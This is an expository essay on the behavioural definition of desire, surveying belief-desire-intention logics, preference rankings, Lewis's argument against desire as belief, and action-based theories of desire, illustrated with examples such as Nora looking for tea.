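# Defining desire by behaviour: choices that maximise the estimated probability of a goal

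## Beliefs, desires, intentions and how they are modelled

Under the behavioural definition of desire, an agent desires a goal when it chooses, from the actions available to it, one that it believes is most likely to achieve that goal. This definition is one answer to the question in the philosophy of mind of what makes it true that somebody wants something.

Wanting something usually has several effects. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she has to wait, she will feel an urge to get up and do it. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and tea seems to her like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects make up the desire and which merely accompany it. On the behavioural definition, Nora's desire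 consists in her choices. Her feelings and wandering thoughts may be good evidence of the desire, but they are not part of it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a starker version of the puzzle. If a person is nothing but a large swarm of particles, what about the swarm could make it true that it believes in extraterrestrial life? Saying that such life exists does not settle the matter, since a parrot could say the same words and a believer could stay silent. One rough proposal is that to have certain beliefs and desires is to act in a way that they would make sense of. The behavioural definition is less ambitious because it takes the agent's beliefs as given and explains only the desires, so a full account of both would still need to explain belief.

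Closely related definitions have been published under other names. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* (Broersen, 2011) defines an "attempt" as a choice that maximises the agent's subjective probability of success. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar test for intention. The closest view in philosophy is the "action-based" theory of desire, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

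### Three attitudes

*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) illustrates the difference between belief, desire and intention with a traveller who, in autumn, has a desire to go to Paris the following spring. The traveller also believes, among other things, that the trip is feasible. If the desire is important enough and the beliefs are favourable, the traveller forms an intention, which settles that the trip will happen but not the dates, means of transport or hotel. Over the winter, the traveller picks a weekend, then the train over the plane, then the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock. The intention ends when the traveller has made the trip or learns that it has become impossible.

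A person can consistently want to spend the same week in Paris and in Spain, but can't consistently intend to do both while believing that they can't do both. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes beliefs, desires and intentions by their roles in a system. Beliefs are the informative component, desires the motivational component, and intentions the deliberative component, which records what the system has decided to do.

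The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model began in the philosophy of planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action and, as Meyer and colleagues stress, refused to reduce them to beliefs and desires. His reason was that people have limited time, and someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore options that clash with it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for an artificial agent with separate stores for its beliefs, desires and intentions.

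Bratman had given no formal semantics. Phil Cohen and Hector Levesque supplied one, and at about the same time Rao and Georgeff (1991) supplied another in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*. Programmers had already begun building BDI systems. According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented BDI architecture was PRS, the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Later applications included fault diagnosis for the space shuttle and an air-traffic system called OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) count dozens of new frameworks a year that combine BDI agents with machine learning.

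Georgeff, Pell and colleagues note in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that a goal in a program of this kind may simply be the value of a variable. That value settles what the system wants, and an engineer can look it up. People and animals have no such variable open to inspection, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues observe that agents that learned their behaviour from data also lack one. Defining desire in terms of choice is attractive for these cases because it doesn't depend on finding such a variable.

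### The tea example

Nora's case, with a few numbers added, can illustrate most of the formal tools. She wants tea but does not know where it is. She thinks it is in the kitchen with probability 0.7 and in the office with probability 0.3. She can go to either room or stay put. If she goes to the right room, she gets tea with probability 0.9, since a mishap such as a broken kettle could prevent it. If she goes to the wrong room or stays put, she gets no tea. Assume that she knows all this. The table gives her chance of getting tea for each action and each place the tea might be.

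| | Tea in the kitchen (Nora's probability: 0.7) | Tea in the office (Nora's probability: 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go to the office | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

Decision theorists call a table like this a decision matrix. The rows are acts, the columns are states (the outside circumstances that determine what each act would lead to) and the cells describe outcomes. In the simplest matrices, each cell holds one definite outcome. Here each cell holds a probability, because even choosing the right room may not achieve the goal.

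The states in the columns must not depend on the acts in the rows. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about a student who breaks this rule. To decide whether to study for an exam, the student draws up a matrix with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass", even though studying affects which of these happens. Not studying is better in each column because it is more fun, so the matrix seems to show that studying is pointless. Nora's matrix follows the rule, because the tea stays where it is whichever way she walks.

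### Possible worlds and degrees of belief

Logicians usually model belief with possible worlds, each a complete way things might be as far as the model goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces them with a woman, Zoe, and a yard she cannot see. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possible worlds. Any hen there would cluck all the time, and any dog would never bark. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so she knows there is one, but only one has a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

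The belief operator B works the same way. The formula Bp, "the agent believes that p", is true at a world when p is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes there. Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, so the actual world may not be one of these worlds. In the standard logic of belief, which Meyer and colleagues use, there is always at least one such world, so no agent believes both p and not-p. If agents in this logic believe something, they also believe that they believe it, and if they do not believe it, they believe that they do not. Less realistically, the truth condition implies that agents believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, because it is true in all the same worlds.

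Nora considers two worlds possible, one with the tea in the kitchen and one with the tea in the office. She believes that the tea is in one of the two rooms, but she does not believe that it is in the kitchen, since it is in the office in one of her worlds. For the same reason, she does not believe that it is in the office. This description is correct but does not help her choose a room, because the belief operator is all or nothing and leaves out that she thinks the kitchen is more likely.

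A subjective probability, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true, where 1 means certainty that it is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means complete indecision. If a set of rival possibilities covers every case, the agent's credences in them must add up to 1. Nora's 0.7 and 0.3 already do, so she gives no probability to a third possibility, such as the tea having run out. If she took that possibility seriously, the table would need another column. The view that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability is called probabilism, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats it as fairly uncontroversial among philosophers.

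The estimated probability of an outcome is the probability the agent assigns to it, which can be badly wrong. Nora's estimate of 0.7 that the tea is in the kitchen would mislead her if the tea were in the office. We still use her estimate to judge what she wants, because someone who looks for tea in the wrong room wants it just as much as someone who looks in the right one.

### Actions, goals and plans

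In the models that follow, a state is one way the world can be at a moment, and an action takes the world from one state to another. A goal is a set of states. It can also be a proposition, since for logical purposes a proposition is equivalent to the set of states in which it is true. For example, the proposition "Nora has tea" corresponds to the set of all states in which she has tea, whichever room she is in.

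Logicians reason about the results of actions using dynamic logic, which they borrowed from computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* traces it to work on proving programs correct, which involves showing that a program always ends in the right kind of state. Dynamic logic has a formula [a]p, in which a is a program or, here, an action. The formula is true in a state when every way of carrying out the action from that state leads to a state where p is true. The formula ⟨a⟩p is true when at least one way does.

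Suppose that the tea is in the kitchen. Then ⟨go to the kitchen⟩tea is true, because the trip can end with Nora holding a cup. But [go to the kitchen]tea is false, because one time in ten the trip ends without one. It would still be false if the kettle failed only one time in a million. Like the belief operator, the formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are, so a definition based on the action most likely to achieve the goal will need probabilities here as well.

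If the agent cannot perform a, then [a]p is true whatever p is, because there is no execution of a after which p could be false. For example, if a locked door makes it impossible to go to the kitchen, [go to the kitchen]tea is true. This can cause mistakes in definitions that use [a]p. Meyer and colleagues use this property in their logic, where they write that a contradiction holds after an action to express that the agent cannot perform it.

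Actions can also be combined in sequence. The expression a;b stands for doing a and then b, and [a;b]p is true exactly when [a][b]p is. A simple plan is such a sequence, for example looking in the kitchen and then in the office. Bratman and colleagues distinguished two senses of "plan". A plan can be a recipe the agent knows, which is really a belief about which steps would produce which effects, or it can be something the agent has adopted and is going to carry out. Nora may know ten recipes for getting tea without having adopted any. Adopted plans are usually incomplete. In Bratman and colleagues' example, a woman has decided to buy a book but has not yet decided which credit card to use.

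### Policies and Markov decision processes

A plan that is only a sequence of actions can fail when one of them has an unexpected result. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, so it also covers states that the agent reaches by bad luck. Policies are usually defined for a Markov decision process, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues define as a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. These probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The policies they define are deterministic and have no memory, so the agent always takes the same action in a given state.

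In Nora's case the states would record where she is, where the tea is and whether she has any. From a state with the tea in the kitchen, going there leads with probability 0.9 to a state in which she has tea and with probability 0.1 to one in which she has none. From the transition function and the policy, a computer can calculate the probability that the agent ever reaches a particular set of states. This makes the model convenient for comparing what an agent does with what it could have done.

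A policy takes the state as its input, and the state includes where the tea is. "Go to whichever room has the tea" is therefore a valid policy, and it does better than any policy Nora can follow, because she cannot see which state she is in. The test that Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from assumes an agent with perfect knowledge of the process, which they themselves call implausible for any agent in a complex environment. The behavioural definition has to compare only the choices Nora can make with the information she has, using her own estimates.

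### Primitive and defined notions

A formal language needs some primitive symbols, which get their meaning directly from the model instead of being defined by other symbols. Further symbols can then be introduced as abbreviations. For example, if "for all" is primitive, its meaning is given by checking every object in the model. "There exists an x that is red" can then be defined as short for "it is not the case that, for all x, x is not red". Adding "there exists" makes such statements shorter but doesn't let the language express anything new.

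The choice of which notion to treat as primitive is sometimes a matter of taste. For example, either quantifier, "all" or "some", can be defined from the other. Similarly, in dynamic logic the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes [a]p as basic and treats ⟨a⟩p as short for "not [a] not-p", while Meyer and colleagues start from the equivalent of ⟨a⟩p and define the other from it.

If desire is primitive, the modeller decides which worlds the agent desires, much as one decides which worlds are compatible with its beliefs, and any connection between desire and action requires an extra assumption. If desire is defined from belief and choice, the definition itself connects desire with action, and two agents with the same beliefs, options and choices must have the same desires. The modeller must then also accept any odd consequences of the definition.

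A logician can introduce the behavioural definition of desire as an abbreviation, in which case it can be more or less useful but not false. Philosophers often want more than an abbreviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions distinguishes a nominal definition, which explains the meaning of a term, from a real definition, which says what the thing itself is. If the behavioural definition is meant to explain what makes it true that Nora wants tea, it has to be a real definition. A single clear case of someone who wants a thing and does not choose accordingly, or who chooses accordingly and does not want it, then counts against it.

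## Logics in which desire is a basic ingredient

Most logicians who model agents take desire as primitive. Their models include a set of desired worlds, and the formula Dp, "the agent desires that p", is true when p holds in all of them. The main logics differ in how this set relates to the agent's beliefs, and some recent ones replace the set with a ranking of worlds from worst to best.

### Desired worlds and chosen worlds

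In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a possible world is a tree of moments, with a branch into the future for each way things could go. Separate relations link each world, at each moment, to the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, to those that fit its goals and to those that fit its intentions. In the version that Meyer and colleagues present, GOAL(p) is true in a world at a given moment when p is true at that moment in every world that fits the agent's goals. Rao and Georgeff require at least one such world, so no agent can have both p and not-p as goals. They later replaced GOAL with DES, for desire.

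In some of these logics, goals and beliefs start out independent, and any link between them needs an extra condition on the models. To ensure that agents believe their goals are possible, Rao and Georgeff require that, for every world compatible with an agent's beliefs, one of the agent's goal worlds is a copy of that world with the same branches or fewer. Suppose Nora's goal is for some possible future to include tea. Each of her goal worlds then has a branch with tea. Every world compatible with her beliefs contains all the branches of one of these goal worlds, so it has a branch with tea too, and she believes that tea is possible.

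Cohen and Levesque have almost the opposite principle, that whatever an agent believes is automatically one of its goals. Their worlds are single histories without branches. An agent chooses some of the histories compatible with its beliefs, and p is a goal when p is true in all the chosen ones. Anything the agent believes is true in every history it can choose, so it counts as a goal. If Nora believes that the shop is shut, then one of her "goals" is that the shop is shut.

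This sounds absurd if "goal" means something she wants. Meyer and colleagues call the notion "realistic preference", a desire already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what is feasible. Nora can still prefer that the shop be open later. Cohen and Levesque's "achievement goal" is closer to the ordinary idea. An agent has p as an achievement goal when it believes that p is false now and p comes true at some point in every chosen history. They then define intention by adding persistence and a belief about the agent's own future action. Sadek proposed a weaker link, in which the preferred worlds only need to overlap with the believed ones. Agents no longer have to prefer everything they believe, but they still cannot prefer what they believe to be false.

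### Wishes and goals in KARO

The KARO framework, named for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities, builds its goals out of something more basic. van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, start from wishes. An agent wishes that p when p is true in every world that is more desirable from its point of view. A wish becomes a goal when it meets three further conditions:

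- p is not yet true.
- The agent can bring p about. Some finite sequence of basic actions leads to p, and the agent has both the ability and the opportunity to carry it out.
- The agent has selected p. The model contains a list of the formulas that each agent has picked out in each state.

Nora may wish for tea and for world peace, but only tea can become a goal, because no sequence of actions she can take leads to world peace. Once she has tea, it is no longer a goal, though she may still wish for it.

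No agent in KARO can have both p and not-p as goals, because one of them is already true and a goal must be unfulfilled. An agent's goals can still conflict, though, because Van Linder and colleagues require only that the agent be able to achieve each one separately. For example, Nora could have the goal of spending her last coin on tea and also the goal of spending it on cake.

### The dentist and the pain

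If desire is defined by a set of worlds, an agent who desires p also desires everything that p entails. The agent desires p when p is true in every desired world. If p entails q, then q is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent desires q. Van Linder and colleagues call this the side-effect problem and illustrate it with someone who wants their teeth restored but does not want the pain that comes with it.

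Restored teeth do not entail pain, since a painless restoration is conceivable. A modeller using KARO can therefore make every world the patient wishes for painless, even if the patient believes that there is no painless treatment. Cohen and Levesque's logic doesn't allow this. A patient who believes that the treatment will hurt can choose only worlds in which it does, so choosing the treatment means choosing the pain. Their definition of intention includes further conditions that avoid this result, but their notion of goal does not.

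All these systems attribute implausible desires to agents on purely logical grounds. Van Linder and colleagues describe an agent who wants to be painted green and therefore also wants to be painted green or crushed under a steamroller, because the first entails the second. The agent also desires every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all the desired worlds. Desires also combine too easily, so an agent who likes a peanut butter sandwich and likes a Camembert sandwich must want both together.

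Van Linder and colleagues accept all this for wishes, because wishes are implicit and don't affect what the agent does until it selects them. Goals avoid this problem because they must be on the agent's list of selected formulas. An agent can select "my teeth are restored" without selecting "I am in pain", and then the pain isn't a goal even if it follows from one. But because the list contains formulas rather than sets of worlds, whether something is a KARO goal depends partly on how it is worded. An agent could have "tea and cake" as a goal without having "cake and tea" as one.

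Meyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Su and colleagues that changes the semantics instead. In a neighbourhood semantics, the model has a collection of sets of worlds rather than a single set of desired worlds, and an agent's attitude towards p depends on how the set of p-worlds relates to that collection. The set of worlds with restored teeth can count as desired while the larger set of worlds with pain does not. The drawback is that an agent can prefer p-and-q without preferring p, for example preferring tea with milk without preferring tea.

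### Ranking worlds by desirability

A ranking of worlds carries more information than a set of worlds. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent two rankings, one by plausibility and one by desirability. The agent believes what is true in all the most plausible worlds and desires what is true in all the most desirable ones. The side-effect problem remains, since the most desirable worlds again form a single set. Souza and colleagues also require an agent's desires to be consistent with each other. They grant that desires in general can conflict, but this simple kind is enough for building intentions. They compare this kind of desire to an overwhelming desire, one the agent always prefers to the alternatives.

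*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) also uses two rankings, but defines desire by the bottom of the desirability ranking. An agent desires p when p is false in all the least desirable states it considers possible. The definition assumes that the agent feels no attraction to the worst states, so when it desires p, every state where p is true has at least some appeal.

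Suppose that the dental patient considers four states possible and ranks them like this, from best to worst:

1. restored teeth without pain
2. restored teeth with pain
3. bad teeth without pain
4. bad teeth with pain

The fourth state, with pain and without restored teeth, is the only worst state. Neither state with restored teeth is worst, so the patient desires restored teeth. The worst state includes pain, so the patient does not desire pain. The worst state also satisfies "restored teeth or pain", so the patient does not desire that either, even though restored teeth entail it.

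The closure now runs in the opposite direction. An agent who desires p also desires p-and-q, whatever q is, because if no p-state is among the worst, no state with both p and q is either. The patient desires "restored teeth and pain", while also desiring to be free of pain. This is less strange than it sounds, since desiring something in this logic means only that it never holds in a worst state. But a single worst state in which p holds is enough to rule out a desire for p. If Nora considers it possible that she gets tea on one of the worst days she can imagine, she does not desire tea. Lorini proves that, if there is a worst state, desiring p is the same as preferring p to not-p when comparing only the worst case of each.

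Lorini's notion of strong desire blocks the inference. An agent strongly desires p when every p-state it considers possible is more desirable than every state without p. On the ranking above, the patient strongly desires restored teeth but not restored teeth with pain, since the second state is better than the third but worse than the first. An agent can also strongly desire p without strongly desiring its side effects.

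Strong desire is a very demanding notion, though. Nora cannot strongly desire both tea and cake if she thinks she might get either one without the other. Tea without cake would have to be better than cake without tea because she strongly desires tea, and worse because she strongly desires cake. In Lorini's own example, two vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each strongly desires both to avoid a collision and to lose no time. These desires are consistent only because a vehicle cannot collide without losing time.

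### What fixes the desire relation?

All these logics determine what an agent desires once the modeller has supplied the desired worlds, the chosen worlds or the ranking, but none determines which worlds or ranking a real agent has. Two KARO models can assign an agent the same beliefs, abilities and action outcomes but different wishes, and the framework has no rule implying that at least one of them is wrong. Van Linder and colleagues acknowledge this. They discuss Aristotle and Freud on the basic human motives, suggest that a software assistant's motives might be those of its user, and then assume that every agent has some fundamental motivation, "whatever it may actually be".

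This grounding complaint matters little for a program whose goals an engineer has written down, but it is more serious for an animal or a trained neural network. Someone who knows the truth condition for Dp still doesn't know what to look for in such an agent.

Souza and colleagues address a related problem, the "semantic gap" between theories of mental attitudes and the programming languages based on them. They connect the two with priority graphs, which order formulas instead of worlds. A program can store a short ordered list of formulas, and the list determines a ranking of all the worlds. A programmer can then locate the desires in a program, but the approach still assumes desires from the start.

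They and Lorini also model changes in desire. In one of Lorini's examples, one of two vehicles at a crossroads learns that the other is an ambulance and comes to prefer every state in which the ambulance loses no time. The logic specifies the new ranking exactly but doesn't explain why the news produces it. A vehicle with no concern for patients could learn the same fact and keep its old ranking.

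The grounding complaint applies to belief too, since the modeller also supplies the worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs. The behavioural definition grounds only desire, by inferring it from the agent's choices. Lorini's extended logic of choice does the reverse, starting from beliefs and preferences and deriving what a rational agent would choose.

### Desires built from beliefs about reward

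Another way to answer the complaint is to derive desires from beliefs alone. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual relations between worlds with a belief base, a list of formulas that the agent explicitly believes. Two of the formulas, "good" and "bad", mean that the agent is rewarded or punished or, on another reading, that it feels pleasure or pain. The agent has an appetitive desire for p if the list contains "if p, then good", and an aversion to p if it contains "if p, then bad".

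A state is attractive if it satisfies at least one of an agent's appetitive desires and repulsive if it satisfies at least one of its aversions, so it can be both. The agent is completely attracted to p when every p-state is attractive, and realistically attracted to p when every p-state compatible with its beliefs is attractive. It is motivated by p if it is attracted to p but not repelled by it, and ambivalent about p if it is both attracted and repelled.

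De Lima and colleagues illustrate the framework with a boy named Bob whose mother wants him to tidy his room. Bob believes that tidying is tiring, that being tired and losing television are bad, and that crêpes are good. At first he prefers not to tidy, because he gets tired in every state in which he tidies. His mother can threaten to take away television if he does not tidy, promise crêpes if he does, or persuade him that tidying isn't necessarily tiring.

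Any two of these reverse his preference, but one alone does not. After the threat alone, both options are repulsive and he prefers neither. If she adds the promise, tidying becomes attractive as well as repulsive, so he prefers it to not tidying, which is only repulsive. She changes his preferences by adding or removing beliefs, without acting on his desires directly.

The framework also handles unwelcome combinations better. As in Lorini's 2021 logic, an agent completely attracted to having tea is also completely attracted to having tea and a broken leg. But if a broken leg is one of its aversions, the agent is ambivalent about the combination rather than motivated by it. Realistic attraction gives an odd result when the agent believes that p is false. No p-state is then compatible with its beliefs, so the agent is trivially both attracted to p and repelled by it.

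De Lima and colleagues greatly reduce the computation needed by not listing states. Instead, a program works out whatever it needs from the belief bases. A conventional model of a card game in which four players each hold five of fifty cards would need about 5.5 × 10²³ states. On a version of the tidying example with sixty children and 2¹⁰⁸⁰ possible states, their program checked the formula in under six seconds.

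This helps answer the grounding complaint for software, since an engineer can read a program's belief base. As an account of desire, though, it depends heavily on what "good" means. If "good" means only pleasure or reward, the belief does not seem to be enough for desire, since a dieter may believe that crêpes bring pleasure and not want any. Taking "good" to mean whatever the agent wants makes the definition circular.

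### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

De Lima and colleagues place their framework on one side of an old philosophical dispute about how desires relate to beliefs. Followers of David Hume hold that the two are distinct, while according to the desire-as-belief thesis, desires reduce to beliefs. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that decision theory contradicts a precise version of the thesis, in which a rational agent desires p exactly to the degree that it believes p to be good.

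Let V(p) be how strongly the agent desires p, and let P be its credences. In the simplest case, p is either good, with value 1, or not good, with value 0. The thesis is then that V(p) = P(p is good).

1. Rational agents update their beliefs by conditionalising: after learning e, their new credence in anything is their old credence in it given e. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it must hold both before and after such an update.
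2. Learning that p is true does not change how desirable p is. V(p) is an average over the different ways in which p could come true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true. All of them already include p, so learning p leaves the average alone. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
3. By the thesis, V(p) is the agent's credence that p is good. So learning p cannot change that credence either, and P(p is good, given p) = P(p is good). The truth of p and its goodness must be independent in the agent's beliefs.
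4. By the first step, this independence must survive anything the agent might learn. Some evidence destroys it.

Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.5 that she will have tea this afternoon and 0.8 that having it would be good for her, and treats the two as independent. Then a doctor she trusts tells her that they are not both true. She rules out the case in which both are true and scales up her credences in the remaining cases so that they add up to 1.

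| | Nora's credence before | Nora's credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She has tea, and it is good for her | 0.4 | 0 |
| She has tea, and it is not good for her | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| She has no tea, but it would be good for her | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| She has no tea, and it would not be good for her | 0.1 | 1/6 |

Her credence that tea is good is now 2/3, so by the thesis she desires tea to degree 2/3. If she then learns that she will have tea, her credence that it is good falls to 0, and by the thesis so does her desire. But by Invariance, learning this cannot change her desire for tea. The same conflict arises whenever an agent is uncertain both whether p is true and whether p is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inconsistency arises because decision theory has different rules for revising beliefs and desires.

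### Replies to Lewis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the thesis with a similar one that is consistent with decision theory. On his version, the degree to which a rational person desires something equals its expected goodness, not the probability that it is good. For Nora, one can calculate the expected goodness of tea from the cases in which she has it. This is 0 after the doctor's news and stays at 0 if she learns that she will have tea, so the conflict disappears.

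Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this principle. That makes it a weak basis for reducing desire to belief, since a Humean can accept it and add that what is good for someone depends on what that person already wants. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly say that the whole debate is about whether rationality ties desires to beliefs about value, and that people with very different views of value might want the answer to be yes.

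Other replies attack one of the assumptions. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. That theory usually assigns zero desirability to anything the agent is certain of, so the desirability of p generally changes once the agent is sure of it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that what counts as good may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. If so, "tea is good" may express one proposition before Nora talks to her doctor and another afterwards, and the argument cannot treat it as fixed. Most critics accept that the argument is sound and try to limit its consequences, but Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that one of its essential assumptions is false by Lewis's own principles.

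The second step depends on evidential decision theory, which values an act or event by what it would indicate about the world, whereas causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that someone who adopts a version of the causal theory can escape Lewis's argument. They also offer the reply that the argument refutes the thesis only for extremely idealised agents. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, responds that versions of the argument also work in causal decision theory, given certain assumptions about how to formulate that theory. One formulation blocks them, but Williams finds it objectionable for other reasons.

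Lewis's argument does not directly refute the framework of de Lima and colleagues, in which beliefs have no degrees and desires are not probabilities. They acknowledge the dispute in a footnote that cites Bradley and List, who showed that this kind of conflict does not arise under certain conditions that separate evaluative from factual claims. They leave the question of whether their own framework meets similar conditions to future work.

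Even a consistent reduction of desire to belief would face other objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by treating desire as a kind of perception, in which a thing appears good to the agent whether or not the agent believes it is, but rats are a puzzle for this view too. Another objection is that two people could have exactly the same beliefs about how pleasant and how harmful a cigarette would be, and one might light it while the other leaves it in the packet. If beliefs alone determine desires, the two must want the same things.

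## Desire as a disposition to do what one believes will work

According to the action-based theory of desire, the person who lights the cigarette and the one who leaves it in the packet want different things because they are disposed to do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely held theory of desire. Lauria and Deonna's introduction to *The Nature of Desire* (2017) calls it the main dogma of the field, because philosophers often assume it and rarely defend it in detail.

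### From trying to a disposition

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She did not offer this as a complete account, and as Bond notes in *On Desiring the Desirable*, she also held that people must see what they want as good in some respect. As a definition, the remark would mean that people want exactly what they are trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but isn't trying to get one, because there are none in the house and she isn't willing to go shopping.

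On a simple theory, to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about. Something can have a disposition without ever displaying it. A dry sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if it never gets wet. On this theory, Janet is no longer a counterexample, because she would get a mango if it were more convenient.

The simple theory goes wrong when the agent is mistaken. If Nora's tea is in the office but she thinks it is probably in the kitchen, she is disposed to go to the kitchen, which won't get her any tea. The theory also counts tics as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, so the theory implies that she desires to stutter.

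A more sophisticated theory solves both problems by including the agent's beliefs. On this theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about. Nora's trip to the kitchen now fits her desire for tea. The woman with the stutter is not disposed to do things because she believes they will make her stutter. If a doctor convinced her that coffee makes people stutter, she would not start drinking more of it.

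The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes a similar definition from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984). Stalnaker says that someone who desires p is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if their beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. The words "whatever they are" keep expected side effects from counting as desires. Suppose the woman knows that phone calls make her stutter, but she has to make them for work. Given her present beliefs, she is disposed to do something she expects will make her stutter. But if she came to believe that coffee made her stutter and phone calls didn't, she would go on making the calls rather than switch to coffee. When someone desires an outcome, their actions change with their beliefs about how to bring it about, which doesn't happen when the outcome is only a side effect. A single choice isn't enough to show this difference, because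 it may be an equally good way of achieving the aim and the side effect.

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and later in *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith used dispositions to explain the popular metaphor that beliefs aim to fit the world while desires aim to have the world fit them. If Nora believes that there is tea in the cupboard and then sees that there isn't, the belief tends to disappear. If she instead desires that there be tea in the cupboard, the desire tends to remain and dispose her to put some there. Smith argued from this that motivation always requires desire, because having a motivating reason means having a goal, and only a desire can be a goal, a state of mind that the world has to fit.

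None of these versions specifies how likely to work an action must seem, or which action the agent should take when several seem likely to work. The behavioural definition specifies both by requiring the agent to choose the action with the highest estimated probability of achieving the goal.

### Nervous servers and Radio Man

Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault. The belief makes her so nervous that she becomes disposed to serve that way, even though she does not want to double fault.

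One reply is that her disposition is too narrow to count as a desire. If she also believed that stepping over the baseline would lose her the point, she could easily keep her feet behind it, so she is not disposed to do whatever she believes would produce a double fault. But this depends on how anxious she is, and a more anxious player might make every mistake she thought of.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau offer a more general answer, defining desires by their function instead of their effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. Similarly, a tennis player's belief that she is about to double fault may cause her to do so, but that is not the belief's function. A desire, by contrast, has the function of producing actions that satisfy it, even if it sometimes fails.

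This handles the case of the tennis player well, but it makes desires harder to identify from behaviour, since watching what a state causes does not reveal which effects are its function. If functions come from evolutionary history, the account also has the strange consequence that a creature that came into existence by chance could behave just like Nora and have no desires.

Warren Quinn's "Radio Man" is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear music or the news. Quinn thought this state gave the man no reason to turn on radios, and used the case against theories on which desires give people reasons to act. Graham Oddie used a version of the case against Stalnaker's definition. In this version, which *On Desire 2018. Part 02* quotes, a demon has put a chip in the man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he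 believes he can. The chip responds to his beliefs, so mentioning beliefs in the definition does not exclude him as easily as it excludes the woman with the stutter.

Whether the theory implies that Radio Man has a desire for radios to be on depends on how far his disposition extends. If he only ever reaches for nearby switches, he is not disposed to do whatever he believes would get radios turned on, so the theory does not imply that he has this desire. If he would also buy batteries and phone his neighbours about their radios, the theory does imply that he has it, but that is no longer so implausible.

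According to Lauria and Deonna, Oddie and Friedrich think Radio Man lacks a desire because he sees nothing good in turning on radios. Döring and Eker reply that seeing something good in it would not make his behaviour more intelligible, because that evaluation would be just as puzzling. They suggest that he instead lacks wider dispositions, such as dispositions to form long-term plans and policies. Lauria and Deonna question this reply because someone who saw turning on radios as good might be irrational not to do it, however odd the evaluation, and because a policy of turning on radios does not seem much less puzzling than an urge to do so.

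### Acting out of duty

A more ordinary problem comes from people who do things only because they think they ought to. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) discusses an example of Justin Gosling's. After working all morning, Gosling badly wants to go for a walk in the country. As he gets up, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. Gosling spends the afternoon with the man, and later says that he did not want to visit him at all.

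On the action-based theory, he did want to visit him, since he was disposed to do what he believed would get him there. Philosophers including John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon think this confuses desire with the judgment that something is good or obligatory, which can move a person to act without any prior desire. Defining desires by their function does not avoid the problem, because moving people to act may be a function of such judgments too.

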